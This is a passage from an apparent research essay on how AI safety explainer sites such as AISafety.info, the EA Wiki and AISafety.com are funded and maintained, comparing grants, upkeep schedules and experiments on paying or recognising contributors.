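The project continued after the appeal failed. In the first months of 2026, the site was online, someone was updating its code, and the team published at least one new answer.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. They are now final, and the fund expects the round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. AISafety.info's share is about 0.3 percent of that, which is still enough to fund the site for more than a year at the usual rate.

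The $26,000 in matching money will probably be harder to get. Tallinn pays it only if other people give too, and the fund's examples of matching rates range from 50 cents to $3 for each outside dollar. The team would have to raise about $8,700 at the highest of those rates and $52,000 at the lowest. Even $8,700 is about 22 times what the appeal had raised.

The project survived at this scale, but it may not have kept its old staff or pace. The grants up to 2024 could have covered average spending of about $7,900 a month from January 2023 to September 2026 if the Miles money went to the site, and about $5,800 if it didn't. The lower figure is slightly less than the skeleton crew cost. The team hasn't published a list of the people it was paying in 2026, and the latest new answer with a known date is from February. The autumn recommendations make it likely that some paid work will continue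 into 2027, but that work may not include old answers.

### Why grants favour new pages

Most answers written during a three-month fellowship will go out of date after the fellow's pay has stopped. If answers have an 18-month half-life, only about 11 percent of those published on the first day of the fellowship will be out of date by the last.

New pages are also easier to report than maintenance. At the end of a fellowship, the team can send its funder a list of 16 new answers. A maintainer who checks 300 answers and corrects 111 has probably worked much harder, but the site looks almost the same afterwards. The answers will also need checking again next year, so a funder who pays for this work once can expect another application.

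The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method may add to this. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding. For example, the first $20,000 might keep a site's only editor, while the tenth $20,000 might pay for a redesigned logo. Software then cycles through the evaluators, allocating money according to each one's estimates. The evaluators discuss the result and revise their numbers, and the donor can make final adjustments. The fund says the method generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, rather than requiring all of them to be. Checking old web pages is probably one of the less exciting proposals, so it may be at a disadvantage even if every evaluator agrees that somebody should do it.

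AISafety.info's result in 2024 fits this worry. That year the fund added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's estimates. This evaluator accounted for $23,000 (49 percent) of the $47,000 recommended for the site, compared with 9 percent of all the money recommended in the round. The site seems to have had mild support from many evaluators and no strong champion, although evaluators on the main panel allocated it $20,000 themselves.

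Applicants have good reason to offer something new, and AISafety.info's team did so even when asking for help to survive. In its appeal, the team promised a better chatbot, more videos, translations, outreach summits and more articles, but didn't mention keeping the existing 300 answers correct.

Funders do sometimes pay for upkeep. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* report describes a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group behind AISafety.com, to "build and maintain" websites and other digital infrastructure for a year. The grant paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers, and the group had built, maintained or worked closely with about 15 projects, including AISafety.info. If the workers split their time evenly, each project would get about three hours a week. Refreshing AISafety.info's answers would take nearly 11 hours a week in the 18-month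 case, and someone who looks after domain names may not know enough about alignment to do it.

General support, which the site received in 2024 and 2026, avoids part of the problem because the team can spend it on old pages without asking the funder, but it doesn't change what will look good in the next grant application.

### Why a funder might say no

No funder seems to have explained publicly why it turned AISafety.info down. The most obvious guess is that nobody could tell who was reading the site. In the comments on the 2023 application, Rachel Weinberg asked whether the site helped the same people as Miles's videos or different ones. Steven Kaas replied that he didn't know enough about the channel's strategy to compare them, but he thought a website could cover more topics, link to more resources and suit people who prefer reading. That's plausible, but a funder who already supported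 Miles's videos might want to know how many people the site reached that the videos didn't.

Even good traffic figures wouldn't show what the site achieves. At its usual rate of spending, it costs $144,000 a year. If it had 15,000 visitors every month, as it did in one month of 2023, that would be 180,000 visits a year at 80 cents each, counting each visitor once a month. If one visit in 10,000 leads someone into safety research who wouldn't otherwise have gone, the site produces 18 researchers a year for $8,000 each, which would be a bargain. If the rate is one in a million, each researcher costs $800,000. Nobody knows which is closer, and it would be hard to find out with a survey, because most people who change careers have read and watched many things first. This calculation also leaves out readers who become better-informed voters or journalists, whom the site is meant to serve too.

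The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates where more money would have gone. The row that appears to be AISafety.info's, judging by alphabetical order, shows nothing from an extra $5 million and $40,000 from an extra $10 million. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, would have received $220,000 and $440,000 respectively. The fund left out most small amounts, so AISafety.info may have been allocated a few thousand dollars in the first case. Still, the evaluators evidently thought that many other projects had a better use for additional money.

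The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, accept part of this argument. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* says that the camp is no longer the only programme of its kind and that the field's main shortages are now money for salaries and people to manage organisations. A funder who agrees might reasonably pay for jobs before paying to attract more applicants. The organisers countered that new people would still be needed and warned that a programme is hard to restart. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for the camp in both 2025 and 2026, so the case for keeping it running may have been persuasive.

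A refusal may also have little to do with the project. One of the fund's 2024 evaluators wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. When a donor that large changes its priorities, the projects it drops apply to other funders.

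Rejection is common. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 percent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or half of those that passed a first screening. Suppose a project needs one new grant every year and has a 50 percent chance with each funder it asks. If it applies to one funder a year, its chance of going three years without a gap is 12.5 percent. With two funders the chance is about 42 percent, and with four it's about 82 percent. The last two figures are too high, because funders read the same evidence and share some donors, so one refusal makes another more likely. Each extra application also takes hours that people would otherwise spend editing.

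## Explainer projects that paid their maintainers

An explainer project can spend money on software, a burst of new writing, or upkeep. Arbital's investors mostly paid for software, and AISafety.info's fellowships mostly paid for writing. Paying for upkeep means someone is still employed to correct two-year-old pages when they become inaccurate. The best-documented attempt to do this in the field is the EA Wiki, whose main writer was funded by a series of short grants between 2020 and 2022.

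### The EA Wiki and the wikis before it

The EA Wiki is a collection of short reference articles hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare and many other topics. Each article is also a tag that authors and readers can attach to forum posts, and its page lists the tagged posts below the text.

Pablo Stafforini, a long-time Wikipedia contributor, started with $17,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and wrote 80,000 words in six months, according to EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021). The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism community, then gave him $34,200 for another six months. About 55 percent was his salary, and he could spend the rest on assistants and contractors.

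Max Daniel, who assessed the application, was worried because he thought most similar projects had hardly any readers, lacked good content or lost their editors within a couple of months. His examples were EA Concepts, PriorityWiki, the LessWrong Wiki and Arbital. He would have liked Stafforini to analyse why they had failed and explain why this wiki might be different. He also wanted to discuss whether the wiki would eventually work best without paid writers and, if not, which funders should share the cost.

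One reader noticed that Daniel's list omitted LessWrong's new wiki, which Daniel hadn't known about. LessWrong had built it into the forum's tagging system to replace its old wiki, and people were actively editing it. It was a closer precedent than the other four because the EA Forum had copied LessWrong's software and both wikis could draw on people who were already visiting a busy forum.

Stafforini knew that most specialist wikis fail. In a 2021 forum discussion, he gave about a 65 percent chance that he would work on this one full time for at least five more years or find a suitable replacement. An anonymous critic thought a replacement would be easy enough to find and worried more about whether the funding would last. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the forum, had no firm estimate of the long-term cost. One of its staff guessed that volunteers could keep the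 wiki usable on 15 to 20 hours a month, but that it would need about 125 to flourish. The higher figure allowed three hours a year for each of 500 articles, or 1,500 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job.

### The editing festival

In April 2021, the forum held an editing festival to find more contributors, with at least $5,000 in prizes that went to charities. The wiki had about 4,400 views between 1 January and 24 February, and about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May. Part of the increase came from a test that redirected some EA Concepts readers to the wiki.

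People tagged nearly all of the forum's better-rated posts. In the first week of May they added about 100 tags a day, roughly three times as many as a month earlier. The rate then fell back to its earlier level, but this may not have mattered much, since most of the older posts had tags by then and only new ones needed them.

The festival did less for the articles. Almost all the edits came from Stafforini, his paid assistant, and Michael Aird, a volunteer who won the largest prize ($2,000). A month-long event can clear a backlog of untagged posts, but articles need updating for as long as their subjects keep changing.

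### What the evaluation found

One of Stafforini's funders had asked him to get the project evaluated, and he approached Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small research group. The evaluation was partly meant to help Stafforini decide whether to continue. He usually worked 35 hours a week but had recently dropped to about 20. Sempere thought the cause might be burnout, perhaps because Stafforini felt people didn't appreciate the wiki.

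Sempere's *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, published in December 2021, compared the wiki's cost with its output and use. He got traffic data from the forum's staff, counted edits with a script, looked up the price of other kinds of writing and collected forecasts. He had planned to spend 10 to 30 hours on this but spent 50 to 80. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication, so it wasn't entirely independent, though it wasn't very favorable to either of them.

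By September 2021, the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had written 18,000. The first two grants came to $51,200, or 79 cents for each word Stafforini had published. Counting the 200,000 words in his notes lowers that to about 25 cents. Sempere found rates of about 10 cents a word for translation, 30 cents for experienced freelancers and $1.50 for top magazine writers, and concluded that Stafforini was inexpensive.

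The higher price seems fairer to readers, who can't use his notes, although it includes the assistant's pay. Neither price is much use for judging upkeep, because a maintainer who spends a morning finding and deleting two false sentences leaves the text shorter.

The wiki had 68,627 page views in the year to October 2021. The grants came to 75 cents per view, compared with Sempere's estimate of 10 cents for Rob Miles's videos. But the wiki's figure counts only one year of views, and the articles stayed online afterwards.

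Sempere was more concerned about time. Readers spent either 1,016 or 1,800 hours on the wiki that year, depending on the data source, and Stafforini worked between 1,040 and 1,800. For each hour he worked, readers therefore spent about 0.6 to 1.7 hours. Sempere thought this was probably a bad trade, because Stafforini was more experienced than most of the readers. He also recognised that reading time is a poor measure of value, since a reference page, like a search engine, can save somebody hours in a few seconds.

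The trade also depends on how long an article stays useful. Suppose one takes three hours to write and 20 people a month each read it for a minute. After nine months, readers will have spent as long on it as the writer did. They will have spent 20 hours on it if it stays correct for five years, but only four if it goes out of date after one.

Sempere's table of edits shows how few people were doing the work:

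| Contributor | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini | 2,142 | 67% |
| Michael Aird | 734 | 23% |
| 34 other people | 299 | 9% |
| More than 100 other festival participants | 0 | 0% |

The table covers only people named in the festival's results, so it appears to omit Stafforini's assistant. Even so, the wiki's truck factor was almost certainly one or two. Sempere thought the festival had mostly failed to produce lasting editors, and that most people who did edit were already experienced forum users. He also doubted that the wiki gave newcomers anything they couldn't get by writing posts or comments.

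On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten forecasters gave the wiki a 70 percent chance of continuing to exist. Sixteen thought it would get between 3 and 30 percent of the forum's traffic, a range that includes both heavy and light use. Six apparently gave only a 16 percent chance that volunteers would write most of the wiki.

Sempere concluded that the wiki hadn't yet produced enough value to justify its cost, but he still thought it was probably worth funding. Similar projects had failed, so he hadn't expected quick success, and he thought it might take a few years to tell whether the wiki had worked. The forum was also doubling in size each year, which could bring the wiki more readers. But he thought Stafforini could probably find something more valuable to do. He guessed that some research organisations might pay $100 to $500 a month to have their posts tagged and worked into the wiki.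 One such customer would have paid at most $6,000 a year, and Sempere put the wiki's annual cost at about $70,000.

The fund largely followed this advice. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) reported a third grant of $31,300 for five months. Stafforini was to spend 80 percent of his time on the wiki and the rest looking for other projects that might do more good. The fund also paid $1,700 towards the evaluation and invited people to propose similar ones.

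### After the grants

The third grant, which seems to have been the last, probably ran out around mid-2022. Nobody has published a count of the wiki's edits since then, but a few pages give some idea of what happened.

The revision history of the EA Forum Wiki (2021) article on the journalist Dylan Matthews ends with two small edits, made in April and May 2022 by a user called Leo, presumably Stafforini's assistant, Leonardo. Stafforini last changed the introduction to *Wikis*, the EA Forum Wiki's page about wikis, in April 2022. The stored copy is probably from late 2024 or later, since some usernames have a charity-pledge symbol that forum users adopted that year. If so, the text had not changed for more than two years.

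Two articles out of hundreds are too few to show that editing stopped, and neither subject changes quickly, but they are consistent with the wiki's regular editors leaving when the money ran out. Stafforini went on to direct Tlön, which translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. Two undated copies of his forum profile list 4,123 and 4,133 wiki contributions. Between those copies he wrote 28 comments but made only ten wiki contributions, so he was still editing a little. The total is nearly double the 2,142 edits Sempere counted, but the profile may count more than edits, and Stafforini may have done much of the extra work during the third grant.

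Aaron Gertler, the forum employee who had worked on the wiki with Stafforini, left around the time of the evaluation, so the wiki lost both organisers within about a year of its launch. Stafforini had included finding a replacement in his 65 percent forecast, but there is no sign that anyone took over his job full time.

The forum's growth didn't last either. *What are we doing about the EA Forum*, a January 2025 post by its interim project lead, reports that use had fallen steadily since early 2023. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing head of the team recalled wanting to focus on good writing from a small group of strong contributors, but that didn't quite fit the charity's goals at the time, so the team worked on growth instead. This makes the anonymous critic's worry about long-term commitment look reasonable, though it doesn't show that anyone decided to drop the wiki.

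When Stafforini cut back his work while waiting for the third grant, page views hardly moved, so readers may not have noticed the change at first. People can keep reading an article long after its editor has left, especially if they mainly want the list of posts underneath.

The wiki is also a less direct test of paid upkeep than it first appears, because the three grants ($82,500 over 17 funded months) paid mostly for a burst of writing by Stafforini, who could also do upkeep. He told Sempere that he could keep up with new developments, but that only a small fraction of the articles were substantial enough to need updating. He thought he might not have time to keep them all current once the rest had grown. He had moved on by the time the articles were old enough to need more upkeep.

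### LessWrong's wiki

LessWrong's paid staff maintain its wiki as part of running the forum. A team member wrote in 2021 that he was much less worried about people abandoning the new wiki than the old one, because it was closely tied to the rest of the site. If search or login breaks, the staff have to fix it for the forum anyway, which also fixes it for the wiki.

Tags also save editors some work. When somebody tags a new post, it appears on the relevant wiki page without anyone editing the article, so a page might have three-year-old text about a kind of research at the top and a post from last week below it. An AISafety.info answer links to new writing elsewhere only if an editor adds the links.

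Tags can't correct the text, though. LessWrong tried to encourage edits by letting readers vote on them, but this didn't quite work. The EA Forum copied the feature, and Stafforini expected it to help, but he told Sempere in 2021 that it didn't seem to have made a difference.

The wiki's budget is unknown. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, including $500,000 that depended on matching donations. Lightcone also runs a conference venue, so this total is a poor guide to its spending on the wiki. Two percent of the total would be about $26,000 a year, slightly more than the hypothetical $22,000 needed to keep AISafety.info's answers current if they have an 18-month half-life.

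LessWrong's largest recent addition was the collection of Arbital pages it imported in February 2025. The staff's work on older articles is harder to judge because, although each article has a revision history, there is no published count of how many have been checked recently.

### AISafety.com's schedule

AISafety.com is a directory, so its maintainers mostly check dates, links and whether groups still exist. Its *About us* page lists funding of about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This pays for one full-time and one part-time salary, plus costs such as hosting. In 2025, the fund recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group behind the site.

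Upkeep is a large part of the paid staff's job. The site's volunteers usually join for a single project and work on software, design or user research. Few people would volunteer to spend every Monday checking whether a course is still taking applications, and fewer would keep doing it for a year.

For some time, the staff made corrections as they heard about them. By spring 2025, project manager Bryce Robertson had published a schedule of minimum checks as well:

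| How often | What the staff check |
|---|---|
| Twice a week | New events and training programmes |
| Every two weeks | Newly announced dates, changed deadlines and whether applications are open |
| Every month | Broken links in one resource |
| Every three months | Most of the databases, in full |
| Every six months | One whole guide, and updates from the people running active projects |

One database takes its entries automatically from a list kept by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, so its upkeep depends mainly on that charity's staff.

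The schedule lists planned checks, and the team hasn't published a log of completed ones. There is some evidence of careful work, though. Before adding project ideas from older forum posts, Robertson asked at least three of the posts' authors what they would change now. He also kept adding material, including a map of more than 100 local AI safety groups.

An explainer site could copy this schedule by checking its page on expert forecasts every three months and its page on instrumental convergence every two years. Checking an argument might take an afternoon, though, whereas a maintainer can confirm a deadline in a minute. Still, at 1,750 hours per full-time year, the equivalent of 1.25 full-time employees would have nearly 2,200 hours a year. Refreshing AISafety.info's 300 answers in the 18-month case would take about a quarter of that, if the employees knew enough about alignment to do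 it.

### The AI Safety Atlas

The French Centre for AI Safety publishes the AI Safety Atlas, a 600-page textbook whose only full-time worker in 2025 was markov. The team hasn't published an annual budget or a record of how often it revises each chapter. Neither the book nor the centre is on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, so their money presumably came from elsewhere.

A textbook has an advantage over a website that people visit once, because a teacher who assigns the same chapter every few months is likely to notice when its newest example is two years old and has a reason to tell the author.

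One full-time person could manage to check the book every year. At 20 minutes a page, reading all 600 pages would take 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Fixing the outdated pages would take longer, and one wrong assumption in an early chapter could affect several later chapters.

### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has been online since 1995 and is free to read. A small paid staff at Stanford University runs it. Volunteer subject editors help choose authors and review entries, and the authors are experts who write for free.

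Those authors also agree to maintain what they write. The editors ask them to revise their entries every four or five years, and can look for a replacement if an author no longer wants to do this. With about 1,800 entries, a five-year cycle requires roughly 360 revisions a year. The paid staff's job is to make sure that an expert has looked at each entry, so they don't need to be experts on the subject themselves.

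Each entry shows when it first appeared and when its author last revised it substantially, so readers can tell a recently revised entry from one that has had only minor corrections. The encyclopedia also keeps quarterly archives, so scholars can cite a version that won't change.

Unpaid experts have better reasons to write for a philosophy encyclopedia than for AISafety.info. Their entries are signed, other philosophers cite them, and universities recognise them as scholarly publications. Philosophy also changes more slowly than AI, so revising an entry every five years may be enough for Aristotle but far too slow for OpenAI's latest model.

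If 30 researchers each adopted ten of AISafety.info's answers, each would spend about 19 hours a year on them in the 18-month case. That doesn't seem impossible, but somebody would have to recruit the researchers, remind them and replace those who left. The site would also have to give them bylines, which its answers don't have.

The encyclopedia also has an endowment, a fund it invests so that it can spend the returns each year. University libraries and other donors contributed to it. If AISafety.info could safely spend 4 percent of an endowment annually, it would need a $550,000 endowment to cover $22,000 of annual upkeep. That is slightly more than all its known grants up to 2026 combined.

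### How the projects compare

The table uses the four conditions for a lasting site. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public number or record.

| Project | Paid work and money | Online | New material | Checks of old material | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Wiki | One main writer and an assistant until about 2022; about $70,000 a year | Yes | About 83,000 original words by September 2021; later output unknown | Two sampled articles last changed in spring 2022; the rest unknown | About 69,000 page views in the year to October 2021; later figures unknown |
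| LessWrong's wiki | Forum staff; number and wiki budget unknown | Yes | Arbital pages added in 2025; usual rate unknown | Unknown overall | Unknown |
| AISafety.com | One full-time and one part-time worker; about $100,000 a year | Yes | Listings and a map of more than 100 groups | Published schedule; completion unknown | Unknown |
| AI Safety Atlas | One full-time worker in 2025; budget unknown | Yes | More than 600 pages by 2025; later output unknown | Unknown | More than 400 students by 2025 |
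| Stanford Encyclopedia | Paid editors and unpaid authors; endowment, annual budget unknown | Since 1995 | About 1,800 entries, with more still appearing | Every four or five years, with revision dates on entries | Unknown |
| AISafety.info | Paid fellows in 2023, 2026 staff unknown; usually about $144,000 a year | Yes, as of March 2026 | At least one article in 2026; usual rate unknown | Unknown | 15,000 visitors in one month of 2023; later figures unknown |

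The reader figures aren't comparable, because a student may spend weeks with a textbook while a page view may last five seconds. The money figures are more informative. At its usual rate, AISafety.info spent more each year than AISafety.com, yet only AISafety.com has published a schedule for checking old material. A larger budget therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible for those checks. It's harder to tell whether pay explains the other differences.

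Alignment Ecosystem Development lists both sites among its key projects, so they aren't independent cases. If AISafety.info's team wanted to try a similar schedule, it could easily ask the people who designed the original.

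## Whether payment causes better upkeep

AISafety.com has paid staff and a published schedule for checking old entries, while the EA Wiki seems to have lost its regular editors at about the time its grants ended. It's tempting to conclude that paying people keeps pages in good order. The argument would go like this:

1. Explainer projects that pay their maintainers keep old pages in better order than projects that don't.
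2. Pay is the main difference between the two groups.
3. So pay causes better upkeep.

Both premises are shaky, though the conclusion could still be true.

### Why paid projects look better kept

Nobody has measured upkeep across these projects, so the first premise rests mostly on what each project has published, and paid projects tend to publish more. An employee has time to write up a schedule, and a grantee has to report to the funder. A volunteer may recheck 20 answers on a Sunday without publishing any record of it.

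Failed paid projects may also be missing from the record. The EA Wiki's troubles are public because a funder asked for an evaluation, and Arbital's because Andreev wrote a frank post-mortem. Someone who took a $20,000 grant and left for another job with the website half-written has little reason to announce it. Failed volunteer projects go unreported too, probably more often, so it's hard to say which way this biases the comparison.

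The second premise is weaker, because projects that pay staff usually have other support that could also explain their upkeep. LessWrong's wiki has paid staff, but it also has a busy forum whose users would complain if the wiki broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a university, an endowment and authors whose careers benefit from writing for it.

Funders also choose whom to pay. Suppose that of 100 explainer sites, only 20 have founders who will keep the pages in order, paid or not. A funder with good judgement pays ten of those founders, and the money doesn't affect upkeep. All ten paid sites are well kept, compared with ten of the 90 unpaid ones (11 percent). A simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that pay made good upkeep nine times as likely.

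A funder could avoid this problem by choosing at random between applicants it ranked about equally and checking both groups' pages two years later. No funder in this field seems to have tried it. The next best method is to compare one project's paid and unpaid periods, which is roughly possible for AISafety.info and for a yearly index of research called the Shallow review.

### AISafety.info's fellowships

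AISafety.info's first fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, starting in about March 2023. A second fellowship, with at least five places, ran from 3 July to 2 October on the same pay. At 40 hours a week, the fellows earned about $14 an hour.

The fellows published lists of answers for four of those months:

| Month in 2023 | Answers listed | Already in an earlier list |
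|---|---|---|
| March | 23 | 0 |
| April | 26 | 1 |
| May | 20 | 0 |
| July | 16 | 2 |

That makes 82 different answers, or about 20 a month. By October the site had 280 live answers, which leaves 198 that aren't on any of the four lists. If volunteers wrote all 198 between spring 2021 and February 2023, they averaged about nine a month, so the site grew more than twice as fast with fellows. The real difference may be larger, because some of the 198 probably date from August and September, when the second group of fellows was working. Or it may be smaller, because editors could have merged or deleted some of the volunteers' early answers.

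This is decent evidence that pay produces new answers, but much weaker evidence about upkeep. Five people working full time have nearly 870 hours a month between them, or about 40 hours for each listed answer. An answer of a few paragraphs shouldn't take that long, so the fellows were probably doing a lot of work that the lists leave out. In the first list, markov described the 23 answers as examples of what the fellows had written. In July, markov added that they had also put significant work into overhauling live answers after feedback from readers. Those overhauls are the work most relevant to upkeep, but nobody published a count of them.

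The repeated entries may be slight evidence of upkeep. "What evidence do experts usually base their timeline predictions on?" appears in the March list and again in July's, where it counts as new. A fellow may have rewritten the entry after four months, or may have finished a draft that someone had listed too early.

The lists also don't show whether the answers were good. In the comments on May's list from AI Safety Info (2023), a reader asked for help distinguishing two terms from research on the inner workings of neural networks. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. The writer who replied didn't know if there was a major difference either. He made a note to return to the question when he had learned more, and invited the reader to edit the page. His reply was admirably honest,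 but it shows that paying a good writer for three months doesn't immediately make him a specialist.

The unpaid periods are also a poor baseline. June 2023 fell mostly between the two fellowships and would have been the most useful month for comparison, but it has no list of its own. In the run-up to each fellowship, volunteers were trying to win places on it. Applicants to the first had until 6 March to show what they could do, and the June write-a-thon was the main test for the second. Some of this unpaid work happened only because it might lead to pay. The people who won places had already written without pay, so the site would presumably have got some answers from them without the fellowships.

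After October 2023, growth slowed to a net gain of perhaps 20 or 30 answers in over a year, about as many as the fellows listed in a single month. The project still had grants for much of that time, so this wasn't a return to unpaid work, and funding didn't guarantee more answers.

### The Shallow review with and without money

The Shallow review indexes AI safety research projects and lists who is working on each and why. Gavin Leech, a researcher who founded the consultancy Arb, wrote most of the 2023 edition and ended his introduction with "See you in 5 years." He had no funding specifically for the review, but it wasn't quite a spare-time project, because Arb had received an open-ended grant from one of the field's funders.

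After failing to get paid retrospectively, Leech asked donors to fund a 2024 edition. He offered a bare update for $8,000, more checking for $13,000, or a version with academic work and a report for policymakers for $17,000. The $8,000 option covered 80 hours at $100 an hour, about seven times the hourly rate AISafety.info paid its fellows. He raised roughly $10,000, and Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000. The new edition came out after one year instead of five.

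The money probably brought the update forward. Leech's "See you in 5 years" may have been partly a joke, since he had just described how much the field had changed in his first five years. But he had set a minimum price for the update and started once donors met it.

The funders were also backing something that already worked. Leech's application quoted praise for the unpaid first edition. One donor, the researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that Leech had convinced him the old post got enough traffic to be worth updating. Without those readers, the paid edition might never have been made.

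| Edition | Money for the review | Time per entry | Links | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | Unknown | about 200 | A couple of dozen researchers |
| 2024 | about $15,000 | about 1 hour | about 300 | Some reviewers |
| 2025 | Funded, amount unknown | about 2 hours | about 800 | Ten friends, then requests to 50 researchers |

The paid editions are bigger, which Arb Research attributed to a more thorough search and a growing field. It estimated that the field grew around 20 percent a year, which would have turned 200 links into only 288 by 2025, so the more thorough search must account for most of the rest. But the largest jump came between two paid editions. For 2025, the team also built software that collected more than 3,000 candidate links and used a language model to filter them before people reviewed the results. Pay presumably funded some of the extra searching,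 and better tools also helped.

An improvement in accuracy is harder to see. Leech warned that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten false claims. Nanda, who paid for the cheapest version of the next edition, expected errors regardless of the budget and thought readers would point out most of them in the comments.

Readers found mistakes in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. One reader pasted in a correction he had already left on the 2023 edition, pointing out that the review listed a comment as a critique of a research plan when it was a summary. At least one mistake therefore survived the change from unpaid to paid work, although the first correction may have arrived too late for the team to use. Another researcher noticed that the new edition had dropped his work, and the team put the section back.

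For the 2025 edition, which was also funded, the team spent twice as long on each entry and asked many more outsiders to check it. Even so, someone from AE Studio reported in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the company's entry listed three pieces of work with correct links but invented titles, plus a critique that didn't seem to exist. He suspected that a language model had caused the errors. The team had said that it used models only for one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

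In one respect, the Shallow review's format suits funders better than AISafety.info's, because checking old entries produces a new publication each year, with its own date and price. The old edition can go out of date without doing much harm, because readers can move to the next one. An explainer site could try this with the pages that go out of date fastest, for example by publishing a new guide to AI safety organisations each January and marking last year's as an archive.

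### Experiments with recognition

Comparisons within a project can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of other changes that year. Experiments can, because researchers assign rewards at random. The best experiments on reference works tested recognition, which costs much less than a salary.

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia for more than 11 months. Each month, a program listed about 3,000 people who had just made their first edit to an article. Gallus removed vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed, which left about 370, and randomly chose 150 of them for an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Winners received a picture and a message on their user page, and their names appeared on a public list. They weren't told that they had been chosen at random. The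 award carried no money, and most editors use pseudonyms, so it couldn't help their careers.

The study covered 4,007 newcomers. Those who received an award were 20 percent more likely to be active the following month and 13 percent more likely to keep working on articles. They were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. More of them also took on behind-the-scenes coordination and maintenance, which is encouraging for projects that need people to do routine work.

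On a small site, a 20 percent increase adds few people. If four of ten newcomers would have stayed anyway, awards would raise the expected number to 4.8, which is still worth a few minutes' work. AISafety.info had a similar system in 2023. Contributors could stamp helpful feedback, and the team used a score based on these stamps to help choose fellows, so the stamps, unlike Gallus's awards, could lead to a paid place.

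The newcomers in that study had already started editing, but explainers also need experts who haven't, and they are harder to persuade. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) emailed 3,974 academic economists and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their research. They randomly varied the stated number of readers for an article and the possible benefits mentioned to the economist, such as a citation or public acknowledgement.

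In the published version, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2023), 45 percent of the economists who got the basic email said they were willing to contribute. This rose to 51 percent when the email signalled that an article matched their expertise. But none of the email variations significantly affected what people contributed. The economists wrote 1,097 comments, so even if each came from a different person, no more than 28 percent of those invited wrote one. Many economists seem to have said they were willing and then not followed through, much as Qiaochu Yuan did when Arbital's team asked him for maths pages.

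Economists wrote longer and better comments when the article closely matched their own work. The researchers didn't vary this match at random, so the difference could partly reflect differences between the economists. But in an earlier experiment they describe, personal recommendations led Wikipedia editors to make nearly four times as many edits as random suggestions did. This suggests that AISafety.info would probably do better to ask each researcher to check the one answer that explains their paper than to put out a general call for reviewers.

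Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers added text to a random sample of Wikipedia articles about Spanish cities and left similar articles alone. Other people wrote more on the expanded pages for two years, but the effect had disappeared by the third and fourth years. A short fellowship similarly adds text over a short period and then ends. If Wikipedia's large pool of editors stopped responding after two years, a site with a handful of volunteers shouldn't expect new pages alone to attract lasting maintainers.

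### Whether pay drives out volunteers

Pay could make upkeep worse if it weakens people's other reasons for helping, an effect economists call crowding out. Gallus warns that small cash rewards often work less well than none, citing Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who published an experiment on this in 2000. They sent pairs of Israeli high school students to collect donations for charity. Pairs who got only a speech about why the work mattered collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs whom the researchers also paid 1 percent of what they collected averaged about 154, and those paid 10 percent averaged about 219.

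A likely explanation is that a tiny payment makes a good deed feel like a badly paid job. AISafety.info's June write-a-thon carried some risk of this. It offered $2,200 in prizes, including $200 for a serious entry drawn at random. If 30 people had each worked for ten hours, the prizes would have averaged about $7 an hour, and most people would have got nothing. The team ran two more events that year, so it presumably didn't see volunteers losing interest.

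A full-time fellowship, by contrast, adds so many hours that only severe crowding out could cancel the gain. Suppose a volunteer who gives five hours a week becomes a fellow for 13 weeks at 40 hours a week, then never volunteers again because she has become used to being paid. The site gains 455 extra hours during the fellowship and loses five a week afterwards. Those losses would take 91 weeks to cancel the gain, and many volunteers would have left by then anyway.

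The greater danger may be that paying some contributors discourages the volunteers. Someone who checks answers for free might reasonably stop when a colleague gets $2,500 a month for the same work. No one has published figures on how much AISafety.info's unpaid contributors did before and after the fellowships, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happened.

### A survey of software maintainers

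None of these experiments paid people to look after pages for years. The closest evidence comes from open-source software. In 2024, the company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers, 60 percent of whom said they weren't paid. Paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow important security and upkeep practices.

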